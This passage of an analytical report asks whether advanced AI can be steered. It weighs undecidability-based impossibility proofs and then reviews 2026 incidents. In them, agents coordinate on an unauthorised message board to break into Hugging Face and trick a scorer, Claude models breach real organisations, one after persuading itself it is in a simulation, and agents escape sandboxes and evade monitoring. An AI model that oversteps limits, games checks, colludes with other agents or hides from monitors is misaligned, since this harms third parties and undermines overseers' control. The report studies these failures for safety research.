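Yudkowsky and Soares argue only that present methods would fail. Several researchers think results in computer science already prove the stronger claim that no method could ever steer a superintelligence. They build on a theorem Alan Turing proved in the 1930s about what one program can determine about another.

### What no program can decide

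The halting problem is to write a program that reads any program and its input and always reports correctly whether that program will finish or run forever. Turing proved that no such program can exist.

Suppose somebody had written such a program, called Checker. A programmer could then write a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses Checker to predict whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. Contrary loops forever if Checker's answer is "finishes" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". When Contrary is given its own text, Checker's prediction is about Contrary itself, which then does the opposite, so the prediction is wrong. A better Checker would not help, because the programmer could write a new Contrary to match it.

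In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to behaviour in general. Rice's theorem is that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no program can decide, for every program, whether it behaves that way. This holds even for simple behaviour, such as adding one to the input, the example in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025). The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than a hundred lines, which a computer can easily check.

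### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this to AI. It treats a superintelligence as a program that takes the state of the world as input and acts on the result. The program is "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise.

They do not define harm in terms of injury or death. The proof needs only an operation in the programming language, HarmHumans(), that harms people and takes a finite time. It then runs:

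1. Suppose a program called Harm could always decide correctly whether a given program, with a given input, will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation and afterwards executes HarmHumans().
3. HaltHarm harms people if T finishes, and otherwise never reaches the harmful line.
4. Harm could therefore solve the halting problem by judging HaltHarm. Since nobody can solve the halting problem, Harm cannot exist.

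Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program on any input. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every case of the containment problem.

The proof is sound, but the paper's title claims more than the proof shows, and the Max Planck Society's press announcement, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, claims even more. The researchers had become more careful by then. Their preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), called containment impossible in principle. The published version says this only of "total containment", and adds that the best anyone can hope for in practice is an error rate that is arbitrarily small but not zero. The proof doesn't rule out a method that goes wrong once in a trillion decisions.

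### From every program to one program

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied within weeks with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that engineers don't need to judge arbitrary programs. Despite Rice's theorem, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. CSER adds that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

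Alfonseca and colleagues used a puzzle to show how hard checking can be. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that writes the most symbols before stopping of any machine with the same number of internal states. They noted that it was still unknown whether about 40 five-state machines halt. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, have since settled all of them with a computer-checked proof that establishes whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines halts. Methods that each cover a large family of machines settled most cases, but 13 machines needed individual proofs. One of these enters its final loop only after more than 10^51 steps.

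That is a success for the study of particular programs, but the same paper also gives pessimists some support. Determining whether some six-state machines halt already looks very hard mathematically. A 25-state machine halts only if Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is false, and nobody has settled that conjecture since 1742. So even a tiny program can be too hard for anyone to predict so far, and programs are checkable mostly because someone designed them to be.

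CSER's objection needs a small correction. HaltHarm is itself a single short program, yet nobody can write a checker that decides for every input whether it does harm. Choosing a single program is therefore not enough. The designer has to choose the right kind, and the proof contains a good candidate. HaltHarm runs T in isolation, and Alfonseca and colleagues say that this step can't harm anyone, because a Turing machine (the idealised computer in such proofs) has no contact with the outside world. If a programmer deletes the last line of HaltHarm, the remaining program is harmless but can still run any other program. The ability to simulate every program therefore doesn't make a system uncontainable. In this proof, the problem comes entirely from connecting an unpredictable computation to a dangerous action.

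The definition of "containable" also requires more than safety, because a gatekeeper must admit every harmless program as well as block every harmful one. A gatekeeper that blocked every program would be safe but would fail the definition. Developers need only one that blocks every harmful program and admits enough harmless ones to be useful.

Pérez-Acle (2026) shows in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that such a gatekeeper can, by watching a program, eventually detect any forbidden action it takes, but that no checkable set of rules can clear every safe program without also clearing some unsafe ones. Consider a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is harmless if and only if the conjecture is true. If the gatekeeper doesn't have to admit every safe program, it can still use a checkable list that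 includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, and it could leave the Goldbach program off that list.

In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found the obstruction to be "adversarial rather than typical". A superintelligence trying to escape control would be an adversary, so the obstruction could still matter. But if the gatekeeper refuses every program it can't check, an adversary gains nothing by submitting an uncheckable one. The gatekeeper would also refuse some useful work, and nobody has a good estimate of how much.

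*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) suggests asking students which existing systems have claimed abilities that would require deciding a property of arbitrary programs. The same question is a good test of AI companies' claims. No company can deliver software able to verify any AI system, but a company's claim to have verified a particular system may be true.

### A thousand signal plans

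Suppose a city lets a superintelligent AI run the traffic lights at a junction. Engineers write 1,000 signal plans, and a computer checks that none ever gives two crossing streams of traffic a green light at once. Every few minutes the AI picks a plan, using any reasoning at all. A small separate program accepts only a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and if none arrives within a minute, it runs plan 1.

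As long as the equipment works, no plan the AI picks can give crossing streams of traffic a green light at the same time. The proof takes 1,000 checks and doesn't depend on the AI's reasoning, so it holds however clever the AI is. This is consistent with Rice's theorem, which concerns properties that some programs have and others lack. Here every program that could pick the plan has the property, because the lights can't show green to crossing streams whatever the program picks.

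*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general version. A "judge" program checks each output, and the system replaces any it rejects with a safe default. Nobody has to write the outputs in advance, so the judge could approve a formal proof that no mathematician had thought of. The model must be certain to finish running. An ordinary neural network is, because it performs a fixed number of operations, and developers can ensure that a language model finishes by capping the length of its answer.

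The journal version's title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), is bolder than the preprint, which says that making alignment decidable doesn't solve it. Running a model in a loop, as developers do to make an agent, can break the guarantee. The larger difficulty is writing a judge that captures what people value.

### What the list leaves out

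At the junction, the AI could use only approved plans and still hold an ambulance at a red light. It could also cause harm by switching between plans. If one plan ends with the north road on green and the next begins with the east road on green, cars from the north may still be crossing when the east road's light turns green.

Engineers could check all 1,000,000 ordered pairs of plans, or hold the lights red for a few seconds between any two. But some harms, such as gridlock across the city, build up over a long sequence of choices. Whether any sequence of ten plans causes such a harm is decidable, but there are 10^30 possible sequences, and checking them all at a billion a second would take more than 30 trillion years. Pérez-Acle proves a general version of this result. A time limit makes every rule checkable, but for some programs the checker must run the program for essentially the whole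 limit.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the reply about restricted programs. They accept that formal verification works for jobs such as train scheduling, but argue that it cannot help with superintelligence, because a machine that could help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need powerful sensors and have to take the state of the world as its input. They add that its developers would write it in a language that can express any program, but this proves little, since the program that prints "I am not dangerous" could be written in the same language.

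The argument that the world is too complex to model fully is much stronger. Engineers can list a system's outputs but not all of their consequences. For example, whether a vaccination plan does harm depends on the virus, the patients and what governments do next, and nobody can write all of that into a program that checks for harm.

This difficulty has almost nothing to do with the halting problem, though. Even if we had a working Checker, we would know which programs finish but would still have to test the vaccine. People face the same uncertainty about plans from human experts, and they deal with it through trials, gradual introduction and the power to stop. Those methods may well be too weak for a superintelligence that is working against them, but that is a claim about AI and institutions, which no theorem about programs settles. CSER similarly concedes that a system can be predictable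 in principle and still surprise everyone in practice.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) answers Melo and colleagues. He grants that exhaustive search can settle the safety of any fixed, finite system, though it may take impossibly long. But an AI that rewrites its own code becomes a different system with each rewrite. He proves, for a broad class of rewriting rules, that no algorithm can determine for every program whether the next rewrite will change its safety status. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate, and that such a system is no longer general.

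This theorem is also about all programs, so its conclusion doesn't necessarily hold for a program designed by people. For example, a program that always outputs 1 could rewrite itself to always output 2, and so on up to 1,000 before starting again. Its behaviour would never settle, but every output would be a whole number from 1 to 1,000. Similarly, the AI at the junction could rewrite its reasoning every night, and the guarantee about crossing traffic would still hold as long as the AI couldn't alter the small program that accepts its choices.

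Gumbau Mezquita would call that restriction a sacrifice of generality, and that's fair, but the loss may matter little. It is harder to make sure that the AI can't get around the restriction, for example by persuading an engineer to change the program. Gumbau Mezquita also says his result shows only that no algorithm can certify once and for all that self-modifying systems will stay safe, not that they are unsafe.

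*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) makes the more sweeping claim that there are "no computational escape routes" for any approach to AI safety. The junction is a counterexample to the literal claim, because the chooser could be a neural network able to approximate any function.

### Yampolskiy's wider case

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) draws on many fields to argue that people can't fully control advanced AI. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's point that "impossible" can mean either that there is a mathematical proof or that "I can't see any way to do that", and says he is seeking a proof.

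The most formal part of Yampolskiy's case is unverifiability, the claim that nobody can fully verify proofs, software or the behaviour of intelligent agents. Gumbau Mezquita credits him with the term but describes his use of it as broad and informal, and supplies a precise version, which has the limits already described. Yampolskiy accepts that a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses is verifiable and fully controllable. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution to that would also cover the other cases.

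Focusing on the worst case can help researchers look for a solution, but it is a poor way to show that none exists, because easier cases may be solvable even if the worst case is not. Developers also have some choice about which kinds of system they build. Yampolskiy replies that advancing technology will eventually force everyone to face the worst case. He could be right, but this is a forecast rather than a mathematical result.

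He also quotes a "theorem" that nobody can control all advanced AI everywhere. The first proof is that someone could strip the safety features from a program proven safe and release copies that nobody can recall. The second is that someone could independently build an unsafe program. Both are plausible worries about what people would do, and laws and computer security are relevant to them, but neither shows that the original program could not be steered.

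Much of the remaining argument depends on his claim that, where extinction is possible, "there is no such thing as partial safety". If the risk of catastrophe stayed at 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one in a thousand years would be 63%, so small risks matter. But the total depends on whether the annual risk stays constant. If it began at 1% and halved every year, the total would never reach 2%. Neither case offers a permanent guarantee, but most people would much prefer the second.

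Yampolskiy's last argument is a dilemma. If people stay in control, they may give contradictory or malicious orders, but if the AI makes the decisions, people are no longer in control. He illustrates different degrees of control with a self-driving car. When a passenger tells it to stop, a car under "explicit" control stops at once in the middle of the motorway. Under "implicit" control it pulls over where it is safe, and under "aligned" control it works out what the passenger probably wanted and finds a rest stop. Under "delegated" control nobody gives an order, and the car stops at a gym because it judges that the passenger needs exercise.

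The two middle cars are steerable in this report's sense as long as the passenger can still overrule them, and the dilemma gives no reason to think that nobody could build such a car. His worry about malicious orders concerns the ends claim.

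## What AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show about steering

No theorem settles whether people can steer a particular AI system, so the answer depends heavily on how real systems behave. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computers of real organisations during tests. In other experiments, developers made their models behave much better. Either result is easy to overinterpret, because an agent can do something nobody wanted for several different reasons, and not all of them suggest that it would resist correction.

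### Four kinds of failure

Suppose a shop asks an agent to deal with its backlog of complaints and lets it give refunds of up to £50. The agent could fail in at least four ways.

| Kind of failure | What happens in the shop | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | Training has taught the agent to aim for a low number of open complaints, so it closes them unread | It does the same in other jobs, even when honest work would be easy |
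| Overreach | It tries to satisfy customers, as asked, but pays refunds of £200 | Its reasoning mentions the limit before it goes over it |
| Misconfiguration | Staff tell it that it is practising on a copy of the accounts, but have connected it to the real ones | It stops when staff correct the mistake |
| Erratic error | It refunds one customer twice and forgets another | It makes different mistakes each time |

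A wrong goal is the strongest evidence against steerability, because an agent with one may also have a reason to hide it and resist retraining, as MIRI predicts. Overreach is also evidence against steerability, because the people in charge want the agent to respect their limits as well as follow their instructions. Misconfiguration is mainly evidence about the people who set up the agent, although a steerable agent should stop once it discovers their mistake. An agent that makes erratic errors is unreliable but isn't working against anyone.

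Real incidents often combine several of these. Wrong goals and overreach are especially hard to tell apart. If training rewards an agent for closing complaints, closing them may become its only goal. It would usually look just like an agent whose goal is to satisfy customers but which sometimes breaks a rule. To tell which it is, someone has to vary the task or study how the agent learned the behaviour.

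### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, when hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' actions and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

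OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated. About 1,200 of them found one another through an improvised, unauthorised message board. In five days they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the models were "operating under reduced safeguards".

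In the transcripts, agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and METR found none in the sample it checked that had concluded otherwise. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The transcripts support only part of the more charitable account given in some early reports. In July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models were looking for answers to the exercises and might not have thought of the work as cheating. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's own analysis said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

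Most of the agents joined to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, this was the main goal of about 60, while about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. These figures are rough because an AI system classified the agents' goals and METR had no time to check its work closely.

The exercises were partly to blame. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the way the instructions require, so an agent given one of those targets could pass only by cheating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

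Still, an employee can tell someone that a task is impossible. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them tried to. A few agents did show restraint. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another, apparently the one that had first found a way into Hugging Face, vetoed a plan to email a researcher to ask for access to data because it considered this social engineering. The agents had learned some rules about harm, but they seldom put those rules ahead of the task.

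The attack was therefore a case of overreach, and poor test design made it more likely. Whether the agents also had a wrong goal is less clear. A system that had learned to value the score instead of the work would be likely to cheat to pass, and agents spent days trying to get around a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never put in place. But some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others, which a system that valued only its score would not do.

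One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. If so, they may have applied a useful habit in a setting where it did harm, like the game-playing system that kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. This is only a guess, because METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

The low share of agents involved was probably due more to lack of opportunity than to restraint. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the message board were at most 6% of them. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

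This raises doubts about plans to have AI systems monitor one another. Nobody told these agents to cooperate, and many did so somewhat to their own disadvantage. METR had the same problem. Its team could not read so many long transcripts, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it did not say explicitly that an agent had acted deceptively. METR saw no sign that the model had lied but could not rule this out.

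In the transcripts, the agents often reasoned about how to get past automatic checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to deceive people. This is somewhat reassuring because it suggests the agents were not behaving like the patient schemers in the classic argument, though a successful schemer would also have left few signs.

### Anthropic's three breaches

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in six of those runs. The incidents affected three organisations, and the two that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the access.

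All six runs were exercises in finding a piece of secret information on another machine. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company. Its instructions set no limits on where it could look. Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

That is a fair description of how the incidents began, but the three models involved behaved very differently once there were signs that the targets were real:

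- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs. In every one it eventually recognised that the company was real, and it never stopped for that reason. In two of the runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted that what it was about to do would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then talked itself into believing that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks said it was 2026. It published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems.
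- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then worked out that the target was real and stopped without being told to.

In the Opus 4.7 runs, the model overreached after a misconfiguration. The Mythos 5 case was mostly misconfiguration, but it exposes a weakness in steering by rules. The model had the right rule but applied it based on a false belief about where it was. Developers routinely test models in fictional settings, which gives a model some reason to suspect that anything strange is fictional. Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed.

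Anthropic notes that the newest of the three models behaved best and says this is consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. With only six runs spread over three different exercises, the pattern could easily be chance. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but measuring restraint would require knowing how often a model came upon a real system and left it alone, which Anthropic doesn't report.

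### Smaller cases of overreach

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, saw unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of its cyber tests, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, the true rate for tests of that kind was probably between 4% and 14%. The institute tested the models with their safeguards switched off, so the figure is better evidence of the models' tendencies than of what an ordinary customer would encounter.

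Agents in hacking tests are asked to break into things, so they are more likely to break into the wrong thing. Overreach in other tasks is therefore stronger evidence, even when it does little harm. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that went beyond what anyone had asked while searching federal websites in summer 2026. In one case, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Transluce, an outside evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website, but OpenAI had not confirmed this.

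According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 cases in which leading companies' agents did something their users didn't want, escaped from a test environment or made up results. The Hugging Face incident was therefore not an isolated case. We can't estimate from these cases how common such behaviour is, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents did without incident or how many incidents went unnoticed.

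Overreach also led OpenAI to drop its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, according to a September Reuters report, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This counts against steering, because a leading developer could not get its newest model to respect limits consistently. But OpenAI noticed the problem before release and was able to hold the model back, so it had not lost control of it.

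### Erratic errors or wrong goals

If AI systems mostly fail erratically, there is less reason to fear an agent that steadily pursues a wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tried to measure how erratic the failures are. They gave a model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

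Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". In this invented example, the right answer is 10 and each model tries four times.

| Model | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14, 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
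| B | 6, 14, 6, 14 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| C | 12, 16, 12, 16 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| D | 10, 12, 10, 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

Model A is wrong in the same way every time, as a system with a wrong goal might be. Model B is just as wrong on average, but its errors follow no consistent pattern.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Hard questions take longer, which could have explained the result, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts still had more varied errors.

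The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. With increasing network size, bias shrank faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned what to aim at sooner than how to pursue it steadily. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI will sometimes look like industrial accidents and are less likely to look like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

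*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper switches between its technical definition of "incoherence" and the ordinary meaning of the word. Model D's average answer is closer to the right one than model C's, its answers vary less, and its total error is a tenth of C's. Most people would call D more coherent, but its error-incoherence is 50% and C's is 20%. Hägele and colleagues themselves say that a model can make fewer errors and still have higher error-incoherence. A larger model could therefore score as more "incoherent" on hard tasks even though its answers vary less, because its bias fell faster than its variance.

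A second limitation, which affects the steering claim more directly, is that the main tasks had right answers, such as passing a set of software tests. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between what the model does and what training rewarded, and the gap between what training rewarded and what the developers intended. They believe the second gap hardly existed in their tasks, but they worry that it would come to account for most of the errors of very capable models wherever developers specify the objective badly. The paper therefore gives evidence about how steadily models pursue a good objective, but not about how often training gives them a bad one.

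The Hugging Face attack looks like a mixture of the two kinds of error. The failure was consistent in that more than 90% of the agents did the same forbidden thing, although they were talking to one another and so were not independent samples. But the agents were often erratic in the details, raising false alarms, crashing their own runs and seeing patterns that weren't there.

That didn't stop them, partly because they could learn from one another's mistakes. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging many answers reduces variance in proportion to the number averaged, but they expected this to be impractical for agents acting in the world, which usually can't undo an action and try again. The message board was a partial substitute. When one agent's experiment apparently ended its run for good, others warned the rest not to repeat it. The erratic behavior of individual agents is therefore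 less of a safeguard when many agents share results.

### Training models to behave better

The best evidence for steering comes from experiments that changed how models behave. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tried to reduce "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or doing badly on a test on purpose. They taught models written principles against such behaviour and trained them to reason about the principles before acting. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%.

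That is a thirtyfold improvement, and it carried over to situations the model had not trained on. MIRI's premise about training is that developers can't rely on this happening. But the models often wrote that they were probably in a test. The experimenters showed that this belief itself reduces covert actions, so they could not rule it out as part of the explanation.

A model that recognises tests could act covertly far more often in real use than in testing. Suppose it recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those, but acts covertly 4% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test. Its measured rate would be 0.4%, but its rate in real use would be 4% if it never mistook real use for a test.

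Models can also behave worse when they suspect a test, depending on what they think it is for. Mythos 5 did so when it thought it was in a hacking exercise, because an attack looks like the right answer there. To predict real behaviour, developers therefore need either a way to inspect models' motives directly or tests that models can't distinguish from real work, which become harder to build as models get better at noticing small clues.

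AI can also do some of the corrective work. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI agents for alignment research had mitigated all ten failures it had assigned them. If such agents keep improving, the methods for steering AI could improve along with the AI, as Carlsmith hopes.

Ten out of ten is a small sample, though. An agent with a 75% success rate would succeed ten times in a row about 6% of the time. Mitigating a failure is also not the same as eliminating it. And these failures had already been identified, so the result is stronger evidence about correcting bad behaviour than about finding it. The Hugging Face attack went on for days before anyone stopped it, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

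Much of the favourable evidence comes from the companies that sell the models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests and risks, includes the company's own rating of the risk the model poses. Developers know their models best, and Anthropic has published findings that embarrass it, but a developer also decides which tests to run and when the results are good enough for release.

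These experiments show that training can shift a model's behaviour a long way in the intended direction. However, none of them involved a system with a realistic chance of permanently escaping correction, and an agent's incentives may change when it has that chance. The experiments therefore don't show whether the same training would shape the aims of a much stronger system or only its behaviour while people can still punish it.

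### OpenAI's pause and the limits of containment

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for the second time in three months. Condon reported that the decision came hours after the company disclosed the incidents on government websites. OpenAI later described a different trigger, a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, which means the pause began on 20 September, several days before the public heard of it.

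OpenAI used the time to test its defences by having teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. The company fixed those flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down. It said it had not found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

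The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. By 23 October, the company had also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

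These repairs are containment: they limit what an agent can do without changing its goals. An agent that would have joined the July attack might be just as willing to join one in October but be unable to. Containment is still very valuable because it lets developers survive their failures and learn from them. For systems as capable as those of 2026, it may be enough if companies do it carefully.

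The exercise is weaker evidence about much stronger systems. OpenAI's testers were AI agents, so they found only the flaws that agents of that autumn could find in under two weeks. A more capable agent with more time would presumably find others, so the exercise establishes only a minimum for what a stronger system could get past.

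## Steering powerful AI without building one autonomous agent

With its repairs, OpenAI tried to contain agents it had already built. Eric Drexler questions the earlier decision to give a large job to one persistent agent. He argues that people can use AI of superintelligent ability without building such an agent, and that this would avoid many of the problems MIRI describes.

### From services to agencies

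Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes advanced AI as a growing range of services, including the service of developing new services. Translation is one of its main examples. Knowing some history, psychology and chemistry helps a translator, but the task is only to turn one text into another, and it ends when the translation is done. In *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark credits Drexler with realising before ChatGPT that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of interacting services.

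Drexler's next version of this scheme used language models as planners. He proposed "open agencies", in which some models generate many plans, others criticise them, and agents with limited tasks carry out the plan that people select. He wrote then that language models were not goal-seeking agents. That description is less accurate now, because companies have since used reinforcement learning to train models for long tasks.

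In January 2025, Drexler, in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, renamed the pattern "agency architecture" and reprinted his 2019 argument about collusion. That November, Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, turned to motives, under a title that he later said "drops important qualifiers". The January 2026 essay joined the pieces into one argument:

1. Intelligence is a resource that people can put to many uses, not an entity with purposes of its own.
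2. Developers can keep learning separate from acting.
3. A system with a bounded task has no reason to seek power.
4. People already run very large projects by dividing the roles, so that nobody controls or understands the whole.
5. People can therefore divide projects among AI systems in the same way, however capable the systems are, without giving any of them an open-ended goal.

### Testing the premises

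Drexler supports the first premise in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* by pointing out that developers copy models across many machines, combine them with other models and give them thousands of different roles. He thinks people expect AI to be a single creature with a will to survive because every intelligence they have known came from evolution, which eliminated organisms that failed to preserve themselves. Developers, by contrast, select models for how well they do tasks. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, similarly distinguishes the fixed drives of evolved creatures from the narrow, context-dependent targets of digital systems.

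This is a good answer to the claim that an intelligent machine must want to live, but not to MIRI's argument that having any goal gives a machine a reason to survive. Drexler accepts that argument for systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals, and disputes only that high capability requires such goals. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not anyone wants that. Drexler also acknowledges that people can use a resource to build an agent.

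On the second premise, Drexler observes that people call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults for what they can do. In AI, learning and doing can be separated because developers train a model and then freeze it, so they use the same system they tested. Freezing fixes only the weights, however, and an agent can still learn from its own notes or from other agents, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they shared techniques on a message board. Drexler's design addresses this by giving a fixed model a series of separate problems, with no memory of the earlier ones, though this makes the model less useful for work that builds on earlier results over months.

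The third premise matters most. A system with a week and a fixed budget to design a part has no use for power that takes a year to acquire. Drexler adds that requiring a system to finish a job within budget rewards it for using fewer resources. In Carlsmith's comparison between going rogue and behaving, a bounded task reduces *A*, the value to the system of the power it would gain.

But an agent with a limited goal may still use unacceptable means to reach it. An agent told to buy a chemical by Friday for under £5,000 could meet both conditions by hacking into the supplier's price list. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had bounded exercises to complete, and hundreds of them still broke into another company. So giving a system bounded tasks is a good reason to doubt that it would patiently work towards taking over, but a much weaker reason to expect it to respect limits while doing them.

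The fourth premise is clearly true of people. Planning teams, decision-makers, operating units and auditors have together put spacecraft on the Moon, though none of them understood the whole project. Drexler thinks AI systems could fill these roles more reliably than people, because people have personal ambitions. He may be right about ambition, but human organisations also rely on their members fearing prison and needing references for their next jobs, and it isn't obvious what would restrain a model in the same way.

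### A vaccine programme with divided roles

Suppose a health ministry needs a vaccine against a new respiratory virus. It could tell one very capable agent to make the population immune as soon as possible, and let that agent plan, spend, negotiate and report on its own progress. The agent would always benefit from having more money and fewer obstacles, and one of those obstacles would be the regulator. In an agency architecture, the ministry would split up the work instead.

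| Role | Who fills it | What happens in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Competing AI models | One suggests an mRNA vaccine, another a protein vaccine and a third a nasal spray, each with a budget and schedule |
| Choose | People, with advice from competing AI critics | The critics find that the mRNA vaccine needs freezers that rural clinics lack. Ministers choose the protein vaccine and keep the spray in reserve |
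| Execute | Specialised AI agents, alongside human staff | One agent designs the protein, another books factory time, and doctors run the trial |
| Review | Separate AI monitors that report to people | A monitor reports that too few people over 70 have joined the trial, and ministers extend it |

None of these systems needs the goal of making the population immune. The protein designer's task ends when it submits a design. Rejecting a plan doesn't thwart any goal of the model that proposed it, because most proposals are rejected. Drexler also thinks this removes the problem of corrigibility. Any sensible plan includes ways to revise it, so ministers who extend the trial are following the plan and don't have to persuade an agent to let them.

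The ministers' control depends on the quality of the options and advice they receive. If all three proposals came from copies of one model, they might share an omission that nobody at the ministry would notice. In reply to critics, Drexler says that being able to interpret the proposals matters more than being able to interpret the process that produced them. That works for an omission like a missing freezer, but less well for a design whose harmful effects would take ten years to appear.

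*Tools want to become agents* describes another way a single autonomous agent could re-emerge. The ministry asks a planning system for the best plan using the ministry's resources, which include the planning system itself, perhaps the most useful of them. The best plan may therefore be to put that system in charge. Ministers can easily reject this if it is explicit in the plan. They are less likely to notice if each revision gives the system slightly more authority and saves a few days.

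### Fifty workflows and one engineer

Software engineers already do something similar. In 2026 Jarred Sumner used about 50 AI workflows to port Bun, a toolkit he created for running JavaScript programs. A workflow is a preset series of steps in which software hands limited jobs to a model. One engineer supervised the work, which took 11 days.

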